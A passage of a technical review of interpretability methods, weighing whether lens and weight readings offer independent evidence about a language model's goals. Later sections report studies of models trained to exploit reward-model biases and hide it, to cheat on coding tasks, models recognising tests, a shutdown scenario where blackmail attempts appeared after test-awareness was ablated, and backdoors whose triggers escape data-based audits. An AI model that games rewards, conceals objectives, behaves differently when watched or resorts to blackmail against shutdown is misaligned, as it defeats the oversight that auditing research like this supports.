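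The invited review also objects that words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar unembedding vectors, and that the English vectors may be longer. Longer vectors give more extreme scores, so English words would appear at the top of the list more often. This objection applies to the plain logit lens too, which has no fitting corpus. The reviewer still thinks the evidence as a whole favors English as the default, though perhaps not for Chinese models. He and his colleagues tested different models from Gurnee and colleagues, so the size of the effect in Claude is unknown.

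The language of the fitting corpus is easy to vary, but other properties may matter too. Gurnee and colleagues also use the J-lens to look for signs that a model is treating its input as a possible test, and to examine models trained to misbehave. He and colleagues propose checking whether readings about tests change when the fitting corpus discusses oversight more or less often.

### Looking below the level of tokens

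He and colleagues' remedy is to compare lenses by what their top tokens have in common. “London” and “伦敦” have different rows in W_U, but the rows may share a component related to London. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U to find such components. It writes the row for token v as

w_v = μ + Σ_i z_v,i d_i + r_v,

where μ is the average row, the d_i are feature directions shared by all tokens, the z_v,i are coefficients and r_v is whatever remains. At most 128 or 256 coefficients per token are nonzero, depending on the version. The token's score for a vector x that comes out of a lens is then

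w_v · x = μ · x + Σ_i z_v,i (d_i · x) + r_v · x,

so one can see how much each feature contributes. The method doesn't change the lens, and the same features serve for lenses fitted to different texts.

The dominant feature is the one that contributes most to the top token's score. In the example, “London” and “伦敦” had the same dominant feature. At that layer of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts but the same dominant feature on 75%. Across the tested layers, the dominant features matched on 26 to 75% of prompts in Qwen and 44 to 78% in Ministral, and the match rate was always lowest at the earliest layer.

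These figures include prompts on which both lenses gave the same top token, where a match is much more likely. When the top tokens differed, the lenses still shared a dominant feature in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral.

The results are similar when all features are compared instead of only the dominant one. He and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions averaged about 0.70 for English and Chinese lenses, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for two Ministral lenses in the same language. Pairs of different concepts from the same kind of task scored below 0.10. The English and Chinese lenses therefore produce related explanations, but the corpus affects how much each feature contributes. The dictionary can't remove that effect, because x has already passed through J.

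The features also reflect differences in meaning between uses of the same token. The word “bug” has the same row in W_U whether it refers to an insect or a software fault, but different features contribute to its score in the two contexts. In a test with 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per meaning were enough to identify the correct meaning with 90% accuracy, compared with 41% when He and colleagues shuffled the training labels.

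The quality of the dictionary varies between models. When He and colleagues replaced W_U with the version rebuilt from features, the top token stayed the same in 90% of cases for Ministral but only 33% for one Gemma-4 model. Individual features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Two dictionaries can give the same total score but divide it differently among their features.

This dictionary depends on a corpus, even though the rows of W_U are weights and, like ROTATE, it uses the vocabulary as its sample. He and colleagues ran each model on about 2,000 English passages, mostly from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the results in two ways.

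- *An extra training term.* Besides reproducing the rows of W_U, the autoencoder has to preserve the logit of the top token for final-layer vectors from this text. The term penalizes the squared relative error, ((r_v · x) / (w_v · x))², where v is the top token for the vector x.
- *The choice of rows.* In half of the draws during training, every token has the same chance. In the other half, tokens that often rank among the model's top eight predictions on this text come up more often.

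Neither can explain why the English and Chinese lenses disagree, because both lenses use the same dictionary and the texts used to fit them came from another source. But the dictionary may represent common English tokens more accurately than Chinese ones, which could affect how often the dominant features match. The dictionary could be trained without any text by dropping the extra term and drawing all rows equally often, but this would probably make it less accurate. In a trial on Qwen3.5-9B, giving the extra term more weight late in training reduced the error on selected logits but didn't help the dictionary reproduce the rows.

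## Why knowing the input mapping does not tell which inputs occur

A fitted lens depends on its corpus because it contains averages over texts, but a plain weight vector contains none. Even a complete set of labels for the vector's inputs leaves out which inputs tend to occur together, and the meaning of a weight also depends on this.

### A large weight on an input without the signal

Brain researchers encountered this problem with classifiers that use measurements from several sensors to predict, for instance, which hand a person is imagining moving. Many assumed that a large weight meant the sensor picks up the relevant brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why this can be wrong.

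Suppose that one sensor records a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The weights are equally large, but x₂ contains none of the signal, and its weight only subtracts the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

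To find out which inputs carry the signal, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains, each entry of the result is the covariance between one input and the output. If s and d are independent and both have a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The result is

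[[2, 1], [1, 1]] · (1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

The weights (1, −1) are called the filter and the result (1, 0) the pattern. The same filter can go with quite different patterns:

| Inputs | Covariance matrix | Pattern for the weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d | [[2, 1], [1, 1]] | (1, 0) |
| x₁ = d, x₂ = s + d | [[1, 1], [1, 2]] | (0, −1) |
| x₁ and x₂ unrelated, each with variance 1 | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (1, −1) |

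In all three cases the analyst knows which sensor each weight belongs to, and this doesn't help to tell the cases apart.

The uninformative input can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only the first of two channels differs on average between two conditions. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92. Multiplying the weights by the covariance again gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

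*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. A good model may still use age to correct the blood pressure reading, because normal blood pressure depends on age. The paper also mentions lighting as a possible disturbance in images, so the negative half of an edge filter may be there to cancel brightness that both halves share.

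### What a neuron “detects”

The weights show exactly how the output changes if one input changes and the others stay the same. In the first example, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. But people who say that a neuron detects something usually mean that its activation is a sign of that thing, and this depends on which inputs occur.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that a weight vector must be at right angles to a disturbance to remove it, so the disturbance largely determines the weight vector's direction. In the sensor example, the disturbance lies along (1, 1) and the weights along (1, −1), while the signal lies along (1, 0).

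The problem is mild for a language model's token embeddings alone. Each position has exactly one token, so a list of token scores gives a neuron's response to each embedding. But in later layers, the residual stream at each position is a sum of many vectors, some of which regularly occur together. A neuron that responds to color words might need negative weights on the other vectors that usually occur with them.

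*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction between filters and patterns to sparse autoencoders, where a feature's encoder weights act as the filter and its decoder weights as the pattern. The two point in the same direction only if all the features are at right angles to each other. In practice, the encoder weights are tilted away from other features that tend to be active at the same time. The paper therefore recommends using the encoder weights to detect a concept and the decoder weights to specify what it is. Naming a feature by projecting its encoder weights onto tokens calls for caution, because the resulting list may partly reflect what those weights filter out.

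Whether the usual reading is fine depends on the inputs. It is fine if they are nearly uncorrelated and vary about equally, because the filter and the pattern are then almost the same.

### Weights between features that never occur together

A related problem is that weights can connect unrelated features. Researchers believe language models represent many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then have to share directions, which creates these connections.

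For example, suppose a stream has two numbers and represents three topics. Texts about chess put (1, 0) into the stream, texts about taxes put (0, 1), and texts about lobsters put (0.71, 0.71). A later lobster feature takes the dot product of the stream with (0.71, 0.71) and activates if the result is above 0.8.

| Topic of the text | Stream | Input to the later lobster feature | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
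| Lobsters | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | Yes |
| Chess | (1, 0) | 0.71 | No |
| Taxes | (0, 1) | 0.71 | No |
| Chess and taxes | (1, 1) | 1.41 | Yes |

If every text has only one topic, the weight of 0.71 from chess to the lobster feature never makes a difference, even though it looks like a strong connection. It results from representing three topics in only two dimensions. Such weights are called interference weights.

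In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders to stand in for the MLPs of an 18-layer model. They computed the weight between an earlier and a later feature as the dot product of the vector the earlier feature adds to the residual stream and the later feature's encoder weights. For one feature, which makes the model name a game, many of the largest weights were to features with no clear relation to games.

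Their main remedy uses statistics from text. If V_ij is the weight from feature i to feature j, and a_i and a_j are their activations, the corrected weight is

V_ij × average(a_i · a_j) / average(a_j).

If two features are never active together, the corrected weight between them is zero. If each text covered only one topic, the weight from the chess feature to the later lobster feature would fall from 0.71 to 0, and the weight from the early lobster feature would stay at 1. For the game feature, the correction removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

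Ameisen and colleagues point out that the correction, besides removing noise, put many connections with tiny weights near the top of the list, so the ranking depends heavily on the text statistics. The correction also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that switches another off is rarely active at the same time.

They also tried limiting the analysis to a narrow set of inputs. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the weights between these features made sense without any correction. They used the data only to choose which weights to look at.

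In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in small networks that have to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They removed each weight between two features and measured the loss. A weight is useful if removing it raises the loss, and is interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were large and positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests that comparing separately trained models could help filter out interference without further data, but they describe the results as very preliminary. In a more complicated toy network, useful weights and interference overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights wouldn't be enough to separate them.

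### A token that never follows “IN”

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes odd connections that don't involve transcoder features, so the approximation error in those features can't explain them. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no normalization, so the table W_E W_U is an exact part of the model. The token table labels every row and column of W_E W_U.

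The largest entry in the row for “IN” is for “utions”. But “utions” never follows “IN” in the model's training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The label and the number are both correct, but the entry isn't something the model learned about English. The table has nearly 17 million entries, all computed from vectors of only 256 numbers, so training can't adjust each entry separately.

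The model can tolerate this entry because other parts of it outweigh “utions”. To find the entries that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight w changes the model's output on 537 million tokens of text. For an entry in this table, the estimate is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p),

where s is 1 if the first token is present and 0 if it isn't, and p is the probability that the model gives to the second token. A large weight therefore has a low score if the first token is rare or the second is never plausible after it. The score of “utions” was about a thousandth of the highest scores for “IN”. The top two were “T” and “E”, and “E” is the token that completes “ACETYLCHOLINE”, a word from the training data.

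Large weights are only sometimes misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promoted pieces of Chinese characters and improved the predictions. For a feature that responds mainly to French word endings, the largest weights promoted Arabic-script tokens. The size of the weights doesn't distinguish the two cases, though someone reading the token names would probably find the second suspicious.

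Turner and colleagues also expanded the whole model into 331 million weights between tokens, positions and features. Removing the 70% with the lowest scores raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.4, while removing the weights smallest in magnitude did much more damage. Filtering by score still left tens of millions of useful weights, so removing the interference doesn't by itself make even this tiny model readable.

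### Two features for “all”

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia et al.) describes a similar case in Gemma-2 2B. One transcoder feature in layer 18 activates on the word "all", and multiplying its encoder weights by the embedding matrix gives "All", "all" and "ALL" among the top tokens. A feature in layer 20 also activates on "all", but its top tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of these tokens activates the feature when the model runs on them.

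The three tokens are familiar mainly from the names Phnom Penh, de Gaulle and Kaiser Permanente. They probably occur too rarely for a stray connection to increase the training loss much.

The weights were more informative about the layer 20 feature, because its connection to the layer 18 feature was extremely strong. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced the model on “The team completed all”, the layer 18 feature contributed 8.0 to the layer 20 feature's activation, almost as much as the 8.9 from the embedding of “all”.

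Their method, WeightLens, uses both kinds of connection. Its candidates are the tokens with outlying scores and the tokens in the descriptions of earlier features that have unusually strong weights to the feature being described. Those descriptions already exist because WeightLens works through the model layer by layer.

WeightLens then checks each candidate by running the model on it, because the weights alone produced too many false candidates. For example, a feature about insects that live on plants had one of its strongest connections to a feature for lists of frequently asked questions.

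The researchers compared WeightLens with two methods that have a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most. On about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2 2B, WeightLens did at least as well on two measures: whether a language model could use the description to write texts that activate the feature, and whether the feature responded more to existing texts that fit the description than to random ones. WeightLens did worse on a measure of whether the feature activates only on texts that fit. This would be expected if many features also respond to contexts that can't be identified from single tokens.

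WeightLens also produced confirmed descriptions for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2 1B. The activation-based descriptions of the remaining features were poor too, so these features are probably hard to describe by any of these methods.

Running single tokens through the model can also lead to rejecting good candidates. One layer 3 feature activates on code that draws plots, and its weights connect it to a feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither token alone activates the layer 3 feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that only an analysis of real inputs could show whether the connection is meaningful.

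### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is more ambitious than reading single connections because it aims to split all of a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, where each part is one mechanism that the network uses on only some inputs. A matrix can be split in endless ways, and the right split depends on the inputs.

Consider a layer that returns its two inputs unchanged. Its weight matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and two of the ways to split it are:

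- A: [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]
- B: ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), split A is better because each input needs only one of its parts, whereas split B always needs both. Split B is better for the same reason if the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1). The matrix is the same in both cases, so studying it more closely won't show which split describes the mechanisms.

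Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turn this into a training procedure. It splits the network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, while keeping each part as simple as possible and using as few parts as possible on each input from the training data. They tested it on a network that passes five input features through two dimensions. The procedure found one part for each feature, and the parts' directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine of 0.998, but the parts were about 11% too small. Standard matrix methods that use no data, such as singular value decomposition, can't find more than two parts in this network.

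Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that requires less compute. For every part and every input, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. Training also pushes g toward zero, so g stays high only for parts that are necessary on that input. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks they tried, including two that the earlier method could hardly handle.

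*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* replaced the random numbers with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, and split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into parts. The researchers understood these parts well enough to change by hand how the model predicts emotions.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone don't specify which parts the model uses. Their method uses data more than the earlier methods do. It learns activation features and weight parts together, and each feature determines when its part is switched on. The parts must also reproduce the weight matrix's output on real activations, whereas the earlier methods mainly checked the output of the whole network.

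The test covered one weight matrix in each of three models, using 2 billion tokens of text per model. A language model was given four texts that activate one part and a fifth that activates another, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a set of weight parts | 54% | 29% | 60% |
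| Method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also edited the weights of Qwen-3 8B by removing the parts that most affect a chosen feature. The resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the older method. Fitting the parts to real activations therefore seems to help in larger models. But it can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same requirement to the older method raised its scores by only 2 to 6 points.

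### Inputs that a sample would miss

Defenders of weight-only analysis can reply that they want to avoid depending on data, because a sample can miss rare inputs, whereas the weights determine the network's response to every possible input.

Some evidence supports this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used weights to find prompts that activate “dead” features, and Land and Bartolo used them to find glitch tokens. WeightLens found that the layer 3 feature for plotting code also activates on “receptor”, which its published description leaves out. This last case is weaker evidence because the sample did contain the token, which is common in the texts that activate the feature most.

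In the example with three topics, the raw weights also correctly describe how the network responds to an unusual input. The two weights of 0.71 imply that a text about both chess and taxes would activate the lobster feature, even if no such text exists yet. Olah and colleagues stress that interference weights are real connections in this sense, and mention the hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. They think safety research can probably ignore such weights for the most part, but they aren't fully convinced.

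The weights contain connections for both rare and impossible inputs. The connection from "IN" to "utions" and a connection that matters once in a billion texts may look the same in the weights. In the successful cases, researchers used the weights to identify candidates, then ran the model to see which were real.

Filtering the weights with data has the opposite fault of discarding weights that can matter on inputs missing from the data. The correction by Ameisen and colleagues sets a weight to zero if its two features are never active together in the corpus. Braun and colleagues note that their parts will leave out directions with no activations. If a backdoor's trigger is missing from the corpus, both methods would probably discard the weights that implement the backdoor along with the interference. A developer could reduce this risk by using the original training data, which should include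 the examples that taught the model the backdoor. Outsiders usually have to use a substitute corpus.

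## Whether weight readings are independent evidence about a network's goals

A behavior test and a weight analysis filtered with data can both miss a backdoor because its trigger isn't in the data. The two methods examine different things but can fail in the same cases. A weight reading is useful as a separate check on a network's goals only if this doesn't happen too often.

### When two findings count separately

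Two findings support a claim independently if they would not go wrong for the same reason. They can still be related, since a goal should affect both a model's behavior and its weights, and findings about each will often agree when the model has the goal. The problem arises when something else would make them agree even if the model lacked the goal.

Suppose researchers suspect that a model aims for high scores from its graders instead of good answers. A behavior test comes out positive for 80% of models with this goal and 20% of models without it, so a positive result favors the hypothesis 4 to 1. A weight reading comes out positive for 50% and 10% respectively, so a positive reading favors it 5 to 1. If the two methods err independently, we can multiply these ratios, and two positive results favor the hypothesis 20 to 1.

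Now suppose that, after the positive behavior test, there is a 20% chance of a shared fault that makes the reading positive whether or not the model has the goal. The chance of a positive reading is then

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% with the goal, and
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% without it.

The likelihood ratio for the reading is now only 60/28, or about 2.1 to 1, and the combined ratio is about 8.6 to 1. If the odds were 1 to 10 before any test, the probability that the model has the goal is now 46% instead of 67%.

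| Chance of the shared fault | Value of the reading | Both findings together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 5% | 3.6 to 1 | 14.5 to 1 |
| 20% | 2.1 to 1 | 8.6 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.4 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

This calculation keeps the behavior test's likelihood ratio at 4 to 1, which may be too high. If 20% of all models have a fault that makes both tests positive, both come out positive for 52% of models with the goal and 21.6% of models without it. The two results together then have a likelihood ratio of only 2.4 to 1, lower than the behavior test seemed to have alone.

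### Knowing the code and watching the model

Weight readings and behavior tests may share a fault in the input interface. Nearly every weight reading gets its words from W_E or W_U and the token table, and a behavior test uses the same matrices and table to turn text into vectors and back. One could argue that a weight reading therefore depends on inputs and can't be a separate check. Very shallow models seem to support this, because counting both a first-layer head's output table and its results on single tokens would count one measurement twice.

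The opposing view is that knowing an encoding is different from observing behavior. A detective who reads a suspect's French letters and another who listens to the suspect's conversations both need to know French, but the letters are still separate evidence, because French is the same language whether or not the suspect is guilty. Similarly, a model trained to misbehave usually has the same token table as the model it was made from, so the table alone can't explain why a reading is positive for one model and negative for the other.

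I think the second view is right about the table, though the first is right that the reading depends on inputs in a broader sense. Using the same table matters here only if an error in it could produce the same false result in both tests, which is unlikely. A badly wrong table would be obvious because the model's text and the token lists would both be gibberish, so only a few wrong labels on rare tokens could go unnoticed. Gibberish may hide a goal, but it rarely looks like evidence for one. If 20% of readings were gibberish and counted as negative, the rate of positive readings would fall from 50% to 40% for networks with the goal and from 10% to 8% for those without it. A positive reading would still be five times as likely from a network with the goal.

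The text used to fit a lens is more likely to compromise independence, because it can make the lens miss the same things as a behavior test. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in that text, a neuron that is active only after the trigger contributes nothing to the Jacobian lens, and test prompts without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor either. Plain vocabulary projection avoids this fault. He and colleagues found that the choice of text also changes a lens's top tokens.

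A false positive probably spreads from one test to the other most often when a person names the word lists. Someone who has just watched a model flatter its graders may read a list with "score", "points" and "prize" as a desire for reward, where someone else would see a topic such as sports. The same can happen if one language model both grades the behavior and names the lists. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing the words to look for in advance, or by having someone name the lists without knowing which model they came from.

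### A secret word

Researchers test how well readings reveal information missing from a model's output by training known information into the model, so that they can check the answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about one secret word, such as “smile”, but never output the word itself. The training conversations didn't contain the word either, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

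They read activations, not weights. While a model answered ten prompts, they applied the logit lens at layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the whole answer and left out the tokens the model had written. They compared the top tokens with the known secret word. The table gives the share of models for which each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Success |
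|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | 0% |
| Starting the model's answer with a phrase like “My secret word is”, before the game | 15% |
| The same after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% |

The lens succeeded in finding words that the models did not reveal when asked. But the 75% figure allows up to 50 guesses per model, and the researchers needed the answers to choose layer 32, which they picked because the secret word often appeared there. Each secret was also a single token, the easiest case for a logit lens.

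The other language model did better using only the hints. Cywiński and colleagues don't expect this to work for a model that hides an objective, since such a model need not give hints. In this experiment, the other language model and the lens worked from the same ten answers, so a misleading hint might lead both to the same wrong word. Agreement between them would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between findings from separate runs.

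A follow-up by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two other kinds of secret: an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the user's gender, which the model used in its advice but denied knowing. A language model acting as an auditor had to guess each secret. Internal readings consistently helped the auditor, but the best methods, such as writing the start of the audited model's answer, used only that model's output.

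The follow-up also warns that training on a very small set of examples can leave artificial traces in the activations, which make internal methods look better than they are. To avoid this, the researchers mixed the small training sets with at least ten times as many unrelated conversations. Any estimate like the 5 to 1 above may therefore be too high for a goal that a model picked up in ordinary training, if the estimate comes from models with a deliberately trained secret.

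### Two models trained to misbehave

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* bears more directly on goals. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to two kinds of model that earlier researchers had trained to misbehave. This study, too, used activations recorded while the models processed prompts.

The first model had learned that the reward models used in its training, which score answers, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It had also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the top 25 tokens at the start of the model's response to three kinds of prompt:

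- neutral questions, such as “What is 17 times 23?”
- requests that one of the biases applies to, such as a recipe for banana bread
- questions about the model itself.

“Reward” and “bias” appeared for all three kinds, most often for the second. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the plain logit lens didn't show them in the trained model.

The comparison model makes some faults unlikely. If the lens corpus favored the word “reward”, the word should have appeared in both models. But the two models differed in more than their goals. Training had given the first model a belief about reward models as well as a habit of pleasing them, and the words “reward” and “bias” fit the belief as well as the habit. A better comparison would be a model that has the same belief about reward models but doesn't act on it.

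The second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its training had three stages, so Gurnee and colleagues could compare versions from different points:

1. The model read synthetic documents that described ways to cheat.
2. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks taught it to cheat, and it began to misbehave more broadly.
3. Safety training removed the misbehavior in ordinary chats but not in programming work.

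They counted how often words such as “fake”, “trick”, “secretly” and “hidden” appeared among the lens's top ten words on 40 ordinary programming prompts. In one, a user asked for a function to check credit card numbers. When the response began with “I”, the lens gave “code” and “request” for a version without this training, and “fake”, “secretly” and “trick” for the other three versions.

The words were already common after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. They became more common when the model learned to cheat and less common after safety training, which suggests that the weight reading partly tracks the tendency to cheat. However, their early appearance would also be expected if training on documents about cheating is enough to produce them. The weight reading and a behavior test could then share a fault, as in the worked example, because a model trained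 on many such documents may also talk about cheating in the test, whether or not it tends to cheat.

### Why “reward” does not show a goal

A model has the goal of getting reward if its choices tend toward reward across many situations, including those where reward conflicts with the user's wishes. Finding the word "reward" on a token list doesn't establish this, because a model can represent reward without having it as a goal.

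First, mentioning a concept is often enough for it to appear on the list. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy a sentence unrelated to a concept named in the prompt. On two of their three kinds of task, the concept reached the top of the lens on most trials even without an instruction to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. A model might therefore represent "reward" because its training included warnings against chasing reward.

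A direction can also influence a model's choice by pushing it away from the concept the direction stands for. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the direction for "France" in early middle layers made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to.

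The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. "Fake" appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 inserted a made-up bug into a program and presented it as a discovery. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and correctly distrusted them. Only the transcripts show that the word refers to the model's own deceit in the first case and someone else's in the second.

Even when the lens shows words for a plan, the model may not act on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test scenario in which it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model answered, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", but the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs on six versions of the scenario. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", and the model often said in its reasoning that the scenario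 was a test.

To see whether this recognition affected what the model did, they removed the directions for a list of test-related words and ran the scenarios again. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the model now attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is much better evidence than the words alone because it links particular directions to a choice. It also shows a risk that an ordinary behavior test had missed. But the confirmation came from observing the model's behavior after an internal change that the reading had suggested.

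Gurnee and colleagues also tried giving the lens to an automated investigator. In one case, the model could see a reward function that favored even numbers, a user asked for an odd number, and the model answered 42. The lens showed “reward”, “contestant” and “rejection”. The investigator was asked whether the model registered that its answer met a hidden goal and suspected a test. It called the evidence “suggestive but far from conclusive”, which seems a fair description of what such a list can offer.

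The absence of suspicious words is weak evidence too. Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practiced computations can proceed without the concepts the lens detects, and they warn that sufficiently practiced misbehavior might do the same. The lens could also miss a plan that has no single-token name.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Unlike the lens studies, Zhong and Raghunathan start from weights. Their method, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it was made from. If ΔW is the difference between the two versions of a weight matrix, then for any input vector a to that matrix, fine-tuning changed the output by

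ΔW a = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · a) u_i.

This is the singular value decomposition of ΔW. Each v_i is an input direction, each u_i is an output direction, and σ_i is the strength of the connection between them. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, one in attention and one in the MLP. Finding these directions requires only the weights of both models, without any text or token table.

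Even before anyone names the directions, these weight changes can help detect an unknown backdoor, though only when an input with the trigger arrives. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how closely a model's activations aligned with each direction on ordinary conversations, then flagged any input that fell outside the usual range. In eight of nine backdoor setups, this flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts with the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the ninth it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations.

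Zhong and Raghunathan ran three models on a million conversations to learn what the directions represent. For each direction, they took the ten conversations with the highest alignment and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarize them in at most ten words. So they used activations on text to name directions that came from weight changes. They point out that this audit can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger.

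They then checked some of the names by testing the models' behavior:

| | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions with “emoji” in the name | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Responses with emoji, on prompts where they would fit | 26% | 50% | 6% |
| Directions with “step” in the name | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Responses to math problems that use the word “first” | 30% | 77% | 70% |

The main predictions were right. Qwen uses the most emoji, and Qwen and Llama are more likely than OLMo to work through a problem in steps. But the number of directions is only a rough guide, since OLMo used emoji far more often than Llama despite having one fewer emoji direction.

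OLMo's training data is public, which allowed a second check. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the examples, and three directions had names that mentioned them. Political content had no directions, even though it made up about 2 to 4% of the examples. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a topic's presence in the data may not be enough to change a model's behavior, and they recommend behavior tests as the main way to judge their method.

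Most of these findings concern topics and habits, which are weak evidence about goals. The names also don't show whether training pushed the model toward a topic or away from it. When the researchers examined a model fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, many of the conversations at the extremes were about Harry Potter. Someone who knew only the topic might conclude that the model had been trained to talk about the books.

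### A network without words

Some networks have no vocabulary to supply names. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them. The network receives an image of the board and chooses one of four moves. It has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers with one entry per square, which it updates several times before every move. It was trained to win by reinforcement learning, and nobody programmed it to plan.

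The researchers named the channels by looking at where each was active during games. One channel, for example, was active on the squares from which a box would later be pushed right. They found 59 channels that represent future paths of boxes or of the player, and called them path channels. They couldn't name 21 of the others. These names came from activations and the network's later moves, so they depend on observed behavior even more directly than token names do.

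Several tests supported the channel names. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for all the other channels. Changing the activations of path channels according to their names made the network switch to a chosen action in 88% of cases.

Only then did Taufeeque and colleagues read the weights between the named channels. Each set of weights is a small grid, called a kernel, that determines how activity on one square affects nearby squares. In the channels for pushing a box right, some kernels copy activity one square to the right and others copy it one square to the left. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 6, so the box must be pushed right from squares 1 to 5. In an idealized version, the channel changes like this:

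| Step | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plan grows forward from the box and backward from the target until the two parts meet. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. Negative weights between directions make competing plans suppress each other.

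These weights are partly independent evidence for the names. The names came from activations, and the naming procedure did not force the kernels of a "right" channel to move activity right or left. If the names had been wrong, the kernels would probably have shown a different pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, where a program assigned the names by how well each channel predicted future moves.

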